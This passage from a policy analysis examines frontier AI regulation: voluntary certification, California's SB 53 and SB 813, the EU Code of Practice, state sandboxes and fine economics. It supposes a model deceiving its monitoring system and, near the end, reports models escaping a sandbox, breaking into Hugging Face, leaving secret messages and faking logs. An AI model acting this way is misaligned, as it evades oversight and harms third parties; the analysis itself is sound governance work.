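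Repeat checks work best for questions of fact. A second team can measure the smoke from a chimney, or look in a company's logs to see whether a test ran before release. But two assessors can honestly disagree about whether a framework is adequate, so the lessons from Gujarat apply more directly to compliance audits than to judgments of adequacy.

Auditors would also take more care if victims could sue them, but the FRONTIER Act would mostly prevent this. A licensed assessor would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The immunity is understandable, because a specialist firm with 40 staff could not insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work. The main remaining risk for an assessor would be losing its licence, which could happen if models it had approved turned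 out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended a proper remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. Assessors would therefore have a good reason to report weaknesses in writing.

### Protection from lawsuits as a reward

Dean Ball, who elsewhere argues for dividing AI liability by contract, proposes making audits voluntary and rewarding developers that accept them (Ball 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). A government commission would license several private certifiers, and a developer could sign up with any of them. The certifier would write safety standards and audit the developer against them once a year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

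A developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the protection. It would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from an internal test and defrauds people. The developer would still have duties under statutes, including consumer protection and civil rights laws.

Ball chose misuse because he thinks AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he argues that it would likewise be unreasonable to make AI developers pay for everything people do with AI. He prefers private certifiers to a single regulator because they could hire experts more easily, try different methods and compete on cost.

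One objection to Ball's proposal is that victims give up their claims and get only a promise of greater safety in return. Ball points out that roughly half of the money awarded in tort cases goes to lawyers and other costs, whereas the American programme that compensates people injured by vaccines delivers about 85% to victims. But that programme pays victims in place of the lawsuits it restricts, and Ball's proposal doesn't include a similar fund, so a victim who would have received half of an award would receive nothing from the developer.

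He also offers weaker versions. A legislature could limit full protection to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that, courts might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims prove otherwise, or the developer might have no protection. For catastrophic risk, this choice is the most important in the proposal, because the full version removes even the largest claims.

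### Which developers would volunteer?

Suppose certification costs a developer $12 million a year and reduces its expected liability by 40%. A developer that expects to pay $50 million in damages would save $20 million, so it gains $8 million by getting certified. One that expects to pay $10 million would save only $4 million, so it would lose $8 million and stays out. Certification pays off only for developers that expect to pay more than $30 million in damages (12 ÷ 0.4).

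The developers with the most liability therefore join first. Some will be large companies with many users, and others will have dangerous models. This could be an advantage, since a certifier does the most good where the risk is greatest. But joining is not in itself a sign of safety, because it mainly reveals that a developer has a lot of liability to lose. In the earlier example of a penalty default, by contrast, the low-risk developer revealed itself by leaving, because it found it cheaper to prove its case.

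A smaller reward raises the threshold. The first row below uses the 40% from the example, and the other percentages are guesses about weaker rewards.

| Reward for certification | Cut in expected liability | Expected liability above which a developer joins |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection against misuse claims | 40% | 30 |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 15% | 80 |
| A court may consider the audit as evidence | 2% | 600 |

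The reward also depends on the developer having no cheaper way to escape liability. Suppose the developer that expects to pay 50 uses its standard terms to make customers cover 30. Certification would then save it only 8 of the remaining 20, so it no longer joins. Anyone who wants voluntary certification to succeed therefore has a reason to support an anti-waiver clause like the one in SB 1047. The contracts that Ball favours elsewhere could undermine his certification scheme if they let developers shed enough liability.

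Bankruptcy has a similar effect, because a developer that could never cover the losses from a catastrophe may ignore most of them when it decides whether to join. Protection from lawsuits is therefore a weak incentive in the cases that worry legislators most.

### Strict and lax certifiers

Now suppose the developer with an expected liability of 50 could spend 12 to fix a weakness in its models, reducing that liability to 40. The fix might prevent several times as much harm as the 10 it saves the developer, because victims usually recover only part of their losses. The developer won't make the fix on its own, since it would spend 12 to save 10. A strict certifier requires the fix before certifying the developer, while a lax one does not.

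| Choice | Certification | Fix | Expected liability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay out and make the fix | 0 | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| Join a strict certifier | 12 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Join a lax certifier | 12 | 0 | 30 | 42 |

If only the strict certifier exists, the reward leads the developer to join and make its models safer, which it would not have done otherwise. If a lax certifier is also available, the developer saves 6 by choosing it instead. Victims then lose 20 in expected compensation, and nobody is any safer.

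Ball anticipates this race to the bottom and suggests that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would immediately end the protection of every developer it had certified. Even a developer with a good record would then have a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

In the example, losing the protection costs the developer 20, and the lax certifier saves it 6. The threat of revocation works only if the developer thinks the lax certifier has more than a 30% chance of losing its licence (6 ÷ 20), assuming the strict one has none. That threshold is hard to meet. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the government to use it only for serious misconduct. If several leading companies used the same certifier, officials would also hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits because one had misbehaved. A smaller sanction that officials would actually use, such as a fine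 on the certifier, might deter more.

The chemical industry's experience is discouraging for schemes without sanctions. In 1989, after the Bhopal disaster, the US Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt codes on safety and pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied the programme using federal data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. It covered about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

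Members of Responsible Care tended to pollute more than comparable companies outside the programme. They did not improve faster than those companies after it began, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. Participation came with membership of the association, so many companies had not specifically chosen the programme, and their higher pollution is only partial evidence that heavy polluters joined to benefit from its reputation. Their failure to improve faster is stronger evidence that the programme was weak. Members could benefit from its reputation whether or not they did the work, because the association did not require outside verification in those years and had shown little willingness to expel anyone.

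Ball's certifiers would audit developers and could withdraw their protection, two powers that Responsible Care lacked. Whether the certifiers withdrew protection would depend on who paid them. They would compete for business from the developers, much as the auditors in Gujarat competed for business from the factories.

### What happened to California's reward

California came close to testing a version of Ball's idea. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal, sponsored a bill, SB 813. Under the bill's 2025 version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had exercised reasonable care.

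That reward was smaller than it sounds, because a plaintiff who sues for negligence normally has to prove a lack of reasonable care anyway. The presumption might have helped a developer end weak cases early, and a jury might have given it some weight, but a victim with good evidence of carelessness could still have won.

The bill later dropped the presumption. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) no longer lists it among the bill's provisions in January 2026, although the document's cost estimate still allows for it. By then the bill had an unusual set of opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Attorneys of California. TechNet complained that the bill now lacked "clear incentives", which was a fair description because the presumption had been the reward for certification.

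The governor signed a much reduced version of the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to create a process by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". It expressly does not require any developer to hire one, and failing to meet a standard set under the act does not by itself make anyone liable. The only remaining reward is that, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of those standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

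A court would probably have considered a serious audit relevant even without the sentence. The sentence might also help the victim, whose lawyer could ask what the auditor recommended and why the developer ignored it. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for an audit has to weigh that risk against a very slight legal benefit, so the 2% in the table may be too high.

The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework". Its practical value probably lies in regulating auditors rather than developers. When designating auditors, the agency must consider their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also set out how an auditor can lose its designation, for instance by misrepresenting something in an audit report.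 Designated auditors must report every year on their methods and any funding changes that affect their independence.

Developers in Illinois will need competent auditors starting the same month California's process is due. The Illinois act requires "demonstrated competence" but creates no body to certify it, so a California designation could become a useful credential. It would also partly address TechNet's complaint about the lack of certifications. California's law may therefore improve the audits that Illinois requires, even though it gives developers almost no reason to volunteer.

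Under the California process, a designated organisation may still accept payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The act doesn't assign auditors to companies or provide for anyone to repeat the auditors' work.

A separate California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters, one version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, but the final text has no such condition. A register would tell the public who was selling audits and could collect complaints about auditors, whereas designation involves a judgment that an auditor is competent. Anyone who took registration as proof of quality would be mistaken, and auditors would have little reason to correct them.

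### A fixed duty with two routes

The EU's AI Act gives providers a duty they cannot decline to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and it does not reward them for accepting scrutiny. A provider may show that it has met this duty by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. A provider that does not follow the Code must show compliance by other means, and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. Once the EU adopts formal technical standards for this duty, providers that follow them will be presumed to comply.

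Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the act required.

This choice is useful when a company has found a better method. Suppose following the Code costs 12 a year, and a developer can reduce risk just as much for 8 with another system. If it can prove this to the Commission for less than 4, it will refuse to sign, and the public loses nothing. A developer with a worse system can't gain by refusing, as long as the Commission can tell that the system is worse. Under Ball's proposal, by contrast, a developer that stays out has no safety standard to meet beyond the general law.

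The Code includes something close to an audit. As part of the risk assessment, signatories are to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory can skip the outside tests if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched properly and could not find a suitable evaluator. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but its use should be monitored, because a developer could deter suitable evaluators by offering low fees or insisting on approving everything they publish.

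The act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets a fine, it must take into account a company's commitments under the Code, so signing brings a modest legal reward.

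In its guidelines, the Commission also warns that companies that don't sign the Code may receive more requests for information, and suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. A company that rejected the Code may therefore still have to justify each difference between its practices and the Code, which is much closer to the British form of comply or explain than anything in SB 53.

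## When can an agreement with government excuse a developer?

A federal agency can excuse a developer from part of SB 53, even unintentionally, by signing a contract with it. Under section 5(d), the contract prevails wherever the act "strictly conflicts" with its terms. The California Legislature did not define this phrase. It most naturally means that the developer cannot obey both the contract and the act, so a contract that only makes reporting awkward would not count.

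### An incident on a federal network

Suppose a defence agency uses a model to guard its computer networks. On 3 March, the developer discovers that the model has deceived its monitoring system in a way that counts as a critical safety incident. The developer would normally have to report this to California by 18 March, but whether it must do so here depends on its contract with the agency.

| The contract | Report to California? |
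|---|---|
| Forbids the developer to tell any outsider anything about the system | No |
| Forbids disclosure without the agency's written consent | Probably only if the agency consents, but the developer should have to ask |
| Keeps the agency's name and mission secret | Yes, without those details |
| Is silent, but an official asks the developer to keep quiet | Yes |
| Forbids all disclosure, but is between the agency and a reseller | Yes |

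A developer can usually report an event from a secret mission without naming a customer, because the state's form has to include only four items: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer has less room to file a fuller report and redact parts of it. Martinez, writing for the American University Business Law Review, notes that the act's right to redact covers only published documents, and so presumably not reports that go solely to the government.

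The reseller case follows from section 5(d), which covers only the developer's own contracts with a federal body. The duty to warn of imminent danger within 24 hours might still apply even under a total ban, since the developer may give that warning to any appropriate authority, including a federal one.

No developer appears to have invoked section 5(d) publicly. This is only weak evidence that nobody has relied on it, because the act does not require developers to tell the state when they do. If no report arrives, the Office of Emergency Services cannot tell whether a contract forbade it, the developer forgot to file it, or there was nothing to report. Section 5(d) also applies no matter who wanted the confidentiality term. A developer could propose one, and an agency with no interest in California's reporting law might well agree, since the term would not burden it. The legislature could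 fix much of this by requiring developers to notify the Office when a federal contract prevents a report, without disclosing the report's contents.

### What SB 1047 and New York did differently

The California Legislature had drafted a narrower exception for SB 1047 that applied only to the section containing the safety duties, audits and incident reports. The protections for employees were in another section, so a federal contract could not have displaced them. SB 53's exception applies to the whole act, including the ban on silencing covered employees. If a contract required the developer to bar its staff from discussing a system with state officials, an employee could lose the act's protection for going to the Attorney General. She could still go to a federal authority, unless the contract prohibited that too.

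SB 1047 also kept its duties in force for any use outside the contract, even if a federal body had already used or trained the model. Suppose the developer in the example also sells the same model to banks, so what it learned on the agency's network is relevant to them. Under SB 1047, the developer would still have had to assess the model and take reasonable care before supplying the banks. The words "to the extent" in SB 53 suggest the same result, but less explicitly. If the contract covered all information about the model's behaviour, the developer might argue that it could not summarise its risk assessments for the commercial version. It could not claim a right to mislead the banks, though, because it can keep information confidential without making a false statement.

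SB 53 also has a federal exemption that requires no contract. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", an exclusion that a California Assembly committee analysis lists among the bill's amendments. A developer's framework therefore need not address risks from the army's lawful use of its model. But two of the four kinds of critical safety incident do not depend on catastrophic risk, so if the army lost control of the model and someone died, the developer would still have to report it unless a contract forbade this.

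The New York State Senate kept the exclusion for lawful federal activity but left out the contract exception. The RAISE Act exempts only academic research at New York universities and a state research consortium called Empire AI. From January 2027, a developer could therefore have to file a report with New York within 72 hours that California does not require.

To escape that duty, the developer would have to argue that federal law overrides New York's. The argument is strong if the information is classified, because disclosing it may be a federal crime, but weaker if the information is only covered by an ordinary confidentiality term. The closest precedent is probably *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine drowned after his helicopter crashed and his father blamed the design of its escape hatch. The US Supreme Court held that federal interests can protect a military contractor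 from state liability for a design the government approved, but only if the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. *Boyle* concerned damages rather than reports, but a similar warning requirement would improve section 5(d), which excuses a developer from reporting to California even if it never told the federal agency about the incident.

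Section 5(d) also displaces only SB 53, so it would not block claims of public nuisance or unfair business practices. California alleged both when it sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its models' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### Swapping a state report for a federal one

Substituted compliance is a more orderly way to be excused, because the developer must declare that it is using it. The Office of Emergency Services must have designated, by regulation under section 22757.13(h), the federal reporting standard that replaces California's. That standard must be at least equivalent to the state's and intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

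Opting in can leave a developer with a stricter duty than it had before. Suppose the Office designates a federal guidance document with a ten-day reporting deadline. A developer that has opted in and reports on day 12 has broken California law, although the state's own rule allows 15 days. Even if the guidance is voluntary at the federal level, it binds this developer because California penalises failure to meet it. Congress has not passed a reporting duty for frontier developers, so a guidance document may be the most likely candidate for designation.

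A developer can revoke its declaration, and the act sets no notice period. The developer in the example could perhaps revoke on day nine and claim the full 15 days. A court might not accept this, since the incident happened while the federal standard applied, but the act does not clearly forbid it. The Office could prevent this by making revocations apply only to later incidents.

The Office must also revoke a designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent, which could happen if California tightens its own rule. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor asked state agencies in September to recommend how to extend incident reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". If the legislature made that change, a federal standard limited to incidents that cause death or injury would no longer qualify.

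### Utah's exchange of relief for data

Utah can excuse a particular company from state rules by agreement. The state has no frontier safety law, so these agreements do not concern safety frameworks or critical safety incidents, but they show what a government can get in return for excusing an AI company from a rule.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024, amended 2026) lets any company that uses AI in the state, or wants to, apply for a "regulatory mitigation agreement". The company must show that it has the expertise and money to run a test, that the test is suitably limited, that it can monitor the risks, and that the potential benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can extend it twice, to a maximum of three years in total. The office can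 also end it at any time, for any reason.

The office cannot grant relief by itself. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the activity must also sign. The relief covers only the state's administrative enforcement, so patients can still sue. To get relief, companies in the medical pilots must not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of service.

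According to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, relief can be an exemption, a cap on fines, time to correct a breach, or a safe harbour for following negotiated rules. Companies that want to use AI in healthcare submit a proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages long. Once the product is running, they send the office monthly data on safety and adverse events, and the office expects a public report each quarter. The office publishes the agreements and must audit the companies regularly.

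Utah reached its first agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellness app for teenagers. The state gave the company 30 days to correct any case in which the app strayed into conversations that require a therapist's licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

The best-documented agreement is with Doctronic, whose AI system renews existing prescriptions. The system may not prescribe controlled substances, start new treatments or change a dose. In the first phase a doctor reviews every renewal, and in the second the AI may send renewals straight to the pharmacist. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results for the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and passed the other 28 to a doctor.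 Doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. They considered about 9 of the 28 referrals overly cautious.

These figures are encouraging but not independent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and the reviewing doctors were Doctronic's own. The state has since started an independent review. According to a slide the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That comparison is a better test than the raw 91% agreement rate, because doctors also disagree among themselves.

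The state also tightened the terms during the pilot. At first, Doctronic could qualify for the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. It now needs 250 in each drug group and the office's approval, and the state has removed two drugs from the list. A regulator that can cancel an agreement at will is well placed to ask for such changes. California has no comparable power over a federal contract that displaces SB 53.

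### Who was missing from the agreement

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the Doctronic agreement only after the state had signed it. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription requires clinical judgment. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), is dated the next day, and the pilot continued. The state's licensing division, which regulates doctors, had consented by signing the agreement, but no one had asked the doctors who advise it.

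In JAMA Health Forum, Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if its errors hurt patients, according to TechTarget. She also warned that a company may change an AI system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

Utah has since begun sending new medical proposals to a working group of the board and to outside evaluators. In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots, one each for acne, pelvic physical therapy and prescription renewals (FOX 13, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). For the physical therapy pilot, the licensing division agreed not to enforce parts of the state's telehealth, pharmacy, medical and physical therapy laws, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring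 AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes the office's director calling acne "comparatively low risk".

That choice suggests how widely this approach can be applied. Under its stated policy, the office becomes less willing to test a product as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. A bad acne prescription affects one patient, who agreed to use the service and can stop, but a frontier model's release affects people who never agreed to take part in a test. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw the model.

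The rules that Utah relaxes also differ from those in SB 53. A licensing rule keeps a product off the market, so relaxing it produces data that the state would not otherwise have. SB 53 mostly requires developers to supply information, so waiving its duties would leave the state with less information unless it got something better in return. Such an exchange might be reasonable for an audit. Illinois could, for example, excuse a developer from the annual audit if state inspectors had continuous access to its test results. A good substitute for an incident report would be much harder to find.

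### Texas and the SANDBOX Act

Texas created a sandbox, a supervised programme for testing products under relaxed rules, in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. A company applies to the state's Department of Information Resources with a description of its system, an assessment of the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and a plan for dealing with harm. It may then test the system for up to 36 months without some of the licences it would otherwise need. The Attorney General may not pursue it for breaking a rule the state has waived. The company must report every quarter on the system's performance, its risks and users' reactions.

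Texas's sandbox does not exempt companies from the act's own prohibitions, such as the ban on AI systems designed to encourage suicide or crime. A frontier law could use the same structure, letting a regulator relax some duties but not others. The sandbox does not seem to have produced any published results yet. Mondaq's *Utah Approves AI For Prescription Refill Process* suggests that both states' programmes may appeal to a federal government that wants "minimally burdensome" regulation, but that is little evidence of whether they are safe.

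Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, AI developers could obtain two-year waivers of federal regulations and renew them four times, for a maximum of ten years. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme with the agencies whose rules might be waived. Applicants would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers, explain how they would limit those risks, and report harmful incidents afterwards.

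The bill concerns federal regulations, so it would not excuse anyone from SB 53, which is a state law. It would matter more if Congress also passed a frontier safety law such as the FRONTIER Act, since developers might then seek waivers from the rules made under that law. Ten years is also a very long test for this technology. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy is barely three years old, and the company has already dropped the policy's central promise.

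### Project XL

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried a similar bargain with Project XL, which it launched in 1995. A company could propose its own way of controlling pollution at a particular site. If the plan was expected to produce better results than the ordinary rules, the EPA would relax some of those rules. The agency wanted 50 projects, and it took about five years to get them.

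Intel reached one of the first agreements in 1996, for a chip factory in Chandler, Arizona. It accepted a limit on the factory's total air emissions in exchange for being able to change its production processes without waiting for a new permit review each time. Talks over a 3M plant in Minnesota failed the same year, largely because the EPA wanted firmer assurance that environmental results would be better than under the ordinary rules. Congress had given the EPA no clear power to waive environmental statutes, so a company that kept to its agreement might still have been sued for breaking the law.

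Allen Blackman and Janice Mazurek examined 11 early projects in *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations* (2001). Setting up an agreement cost each company over $450,000 on average, mostly for dealing with the EPA rather than negotiating with local groups. Complex proposals cost the most, although the programme existed to encourage new ideas. Blackman and Mazurek concluded that the programme favoured large companies.

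The cost would not deter a large frontier developer, which might spend $450,000 on an agreement that saved it one $4 million audit. Finding a baseline would be harder. Intel's emissions limit was in tons, so anyone with the figures could compare its emissions with what the permits allowed. Nobody can measure a model's catastrophic risk that way, and a regulator that relaxed a safety duty in exchange for "better safety" would largely be relying on the developer's word. The regulator would do better to ask for things it can count, such as earlier reports or more hours of access for inspectors.

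| Programme | What the government can relax | Longest term | What the company owes | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | State rules, if the agency in charge agrees | 3 years | Monthly, quarterly and annual reports; audits | Early data from Doctronic |
| Texas | State licences and rules, but not the act's own bans | 3 years, or longer for good cause | Quarterly reports | None published so far |
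| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Federal regulations | 10 years | A plan for limiting risks; incident reports | Not in force |
| Project XL | Federal environmental rules at one site | Varied | Better environmental results than the rules required | About 50 projects; over $450,000 each to set up in an early sample |

### Promises with nothing to waive

The federal government has also sought voluntary promises from developers. A company can break these without breaking the law, so it needs no waiver. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a "joint commitment" and "statement of principles" under which the companies voluntarily accept "robust internal controls". An executive order reported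 in June 2026 provided for voluntary federal review of models before release.

The Accord could still have some legal effect in California. A signatory that falsely told the public it had the promised controls against catastrophic risk might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements. But the Accord is probably not a contract for the purposes of section 5(d), and even if it were, a statement of principles is unlikely to conflict strictly with a reporting deadline.

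A pre-release review is more likely to create such a conflict, because an agency that tests an unreleased model will usually sign an access agreement with the developer. The federal AI Safety Institute signed such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. A new agreement might forbid the developer to disclose anything that happens during testing, and the model might deceive the developer's monitoring while federal staff are testing its biology skills. SB 53 excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke, but this test was not, so the developer would normally have to report a serious case. If the agreement is a contract, section 5(d) could remove that duty, and the developer would avoid a mandatory report because it had volunteered for a review.

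## Are duties that cannot be waived enforced?

Nobody appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53, although its duties have applied since January 2026. Every developer may have complied, some may have broken the law undetected, or California may have found violations and not acted. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the act, according to Mission Local.

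A developer that cares only about money will obey a duty if

chance of paying × penalty > gain from the breach.

The developer pays a penalty only if somebody notices the breach, the enforcer decides to act, and a court agrees. If each step is 50% likely, the developer pays one time in eight. A $1 million penalty then deters only breaches worth less than $125,000 to the developer.

### Eight minutes of revenue

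| Law | Who can seek the fine | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney General only | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Attorney General; a state oversight office for unfiled disclosure statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for an unfiled statement |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | The state; no private lawsuits | $3 million per violation |
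| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* explains that an amendment cut New York's maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But New York has a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services that large developers pay for and that can write further reporting rules. In California, incident reports go to an emergency agency instead.

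SB 53 sets penalties only for large frontier developers, so it names no fine for a smaller one that neglects its own, lighter duties.

In August 2026, Reuters cited an unnamed source who put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at more than $65 billion. At that rate, the company takes in about $178 million a day, and an amount equal to SB 53's maximum penalty in about eight minutes. The $65 billion figure is unaudited, but Anthropic has since filed registration papers for a share offering, which should contain audited figures. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites an amended version of those papers from November.

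A developer's gain from breaking the law can be much smaller than its revenue. Suppose a test that the developer promised in its framework would delay a new model by a week, and the model would raise revenue by 2%. Skipping the test would be worth about $25 million (7 days × $178 million in daily revenue × 0.02).

| Maximum fine | Chance of paying needed to deter a breach worth $25 million |
|---|---|
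| $1 million (California) | Even certainty is not enough |
| $3 million (Illinois, or a repeat violation in New York) | Even certainty is not enough |
| $150 million (EU, on turnover of $5 billion) | 17% |
| $1.95 billion (EU, on turnover of $65 billion) | 1.3% |

The table includes a lower turnover because the EU bases its fine on turnover in the previous financial year, which may be far lower for a fast-growing company. The Commission would also rarely impose the maximum fine.

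California could narrow the gap by counting each day of a breach as a separate violation. SB 53 does not specify whether a developer that runs a model for 25 days without a promised safeguard has committed one violation or 25. A company that is sued can also lose customers and staff, and one about to sell shares to the public has particular reason to avoid that. But this risk depends on publicity, so it does little to deter a breach that nobody outside the company knows about.

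### The report that only the developer can file

Anyone can see when a framework is missing from a developer's website, but the developer may be the only one who knows about an incident inside its network. The law therefore relies on the developer to report such incidents itself.

Suppose a report would lead to investigations and lawsuits that cost the developer $20 million. If the developer stays silent, it pays nothing unless somebody finds out, in which case it pays the same $20 million plus a $1 million penalty. If the chance of discovery is *q*, silence costs $21*q* million on average, so reporting is cheaper only if *q* is above 20/21, or about 95%. A $100 million penalty would lower that threshold to about 17%.

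The California Legislature made reporting less risky for developers by exempting the reports from the public records law. But the Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to other state agencies, so a developer cannot be sure that only the Office will see it. Regulators in other fields often reduce the fine for companies that report their own violations, though California can offer only a small reduction because its maximum fine is $1 million.

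Employees can help uncover violations, and SB 53 gives covered employees considerable help if they sue over retaliation. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also order the developer to pay her legal fees if she wins.

### An attack that did not count

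In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service for fetching software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into it using stolen credentials and other methods.

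About 700 agents (copies of the models working on their own) took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face stopped it without help and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and at least three do not fit.

| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face attack | Reportable? |
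|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights, resulting in death or injury | No reported theft of weights and no injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | An unsupervised cyberattack, but without mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, showing materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed | Possibly |

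Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that it was far from clear that the models met every part of the deception category. They noted that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A METR investigation published in late August found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue.

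The act's exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking. KQED describes the exception more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The remaining question is whether the attack demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest requirement to meet. The attack caused limited financial damage, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities arguably raises the risk somewhat. But SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control as two ways a catastrophe could happen, and these agents did both. A developer could reasonably have reported the attack, but its lawyers could also have advised that the law did not require a report.

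The state took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the 10 August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. METR had not yet published its findings about the logs. The office later told Mission Local that the act was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

A high reporting threshold is sensible in that officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. But an SB 53 report needs only four items of information, and a swarm of agents breaking into another company hardly seems trivial. Oddly, the law also lets a developer whose most dangerous model is stolen wait to report the theft until someone is hurt, unless the incident falls into another category.

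New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so OpenAI could make the same argument there. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and did not require an injury. But the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that under SB 1047 too.

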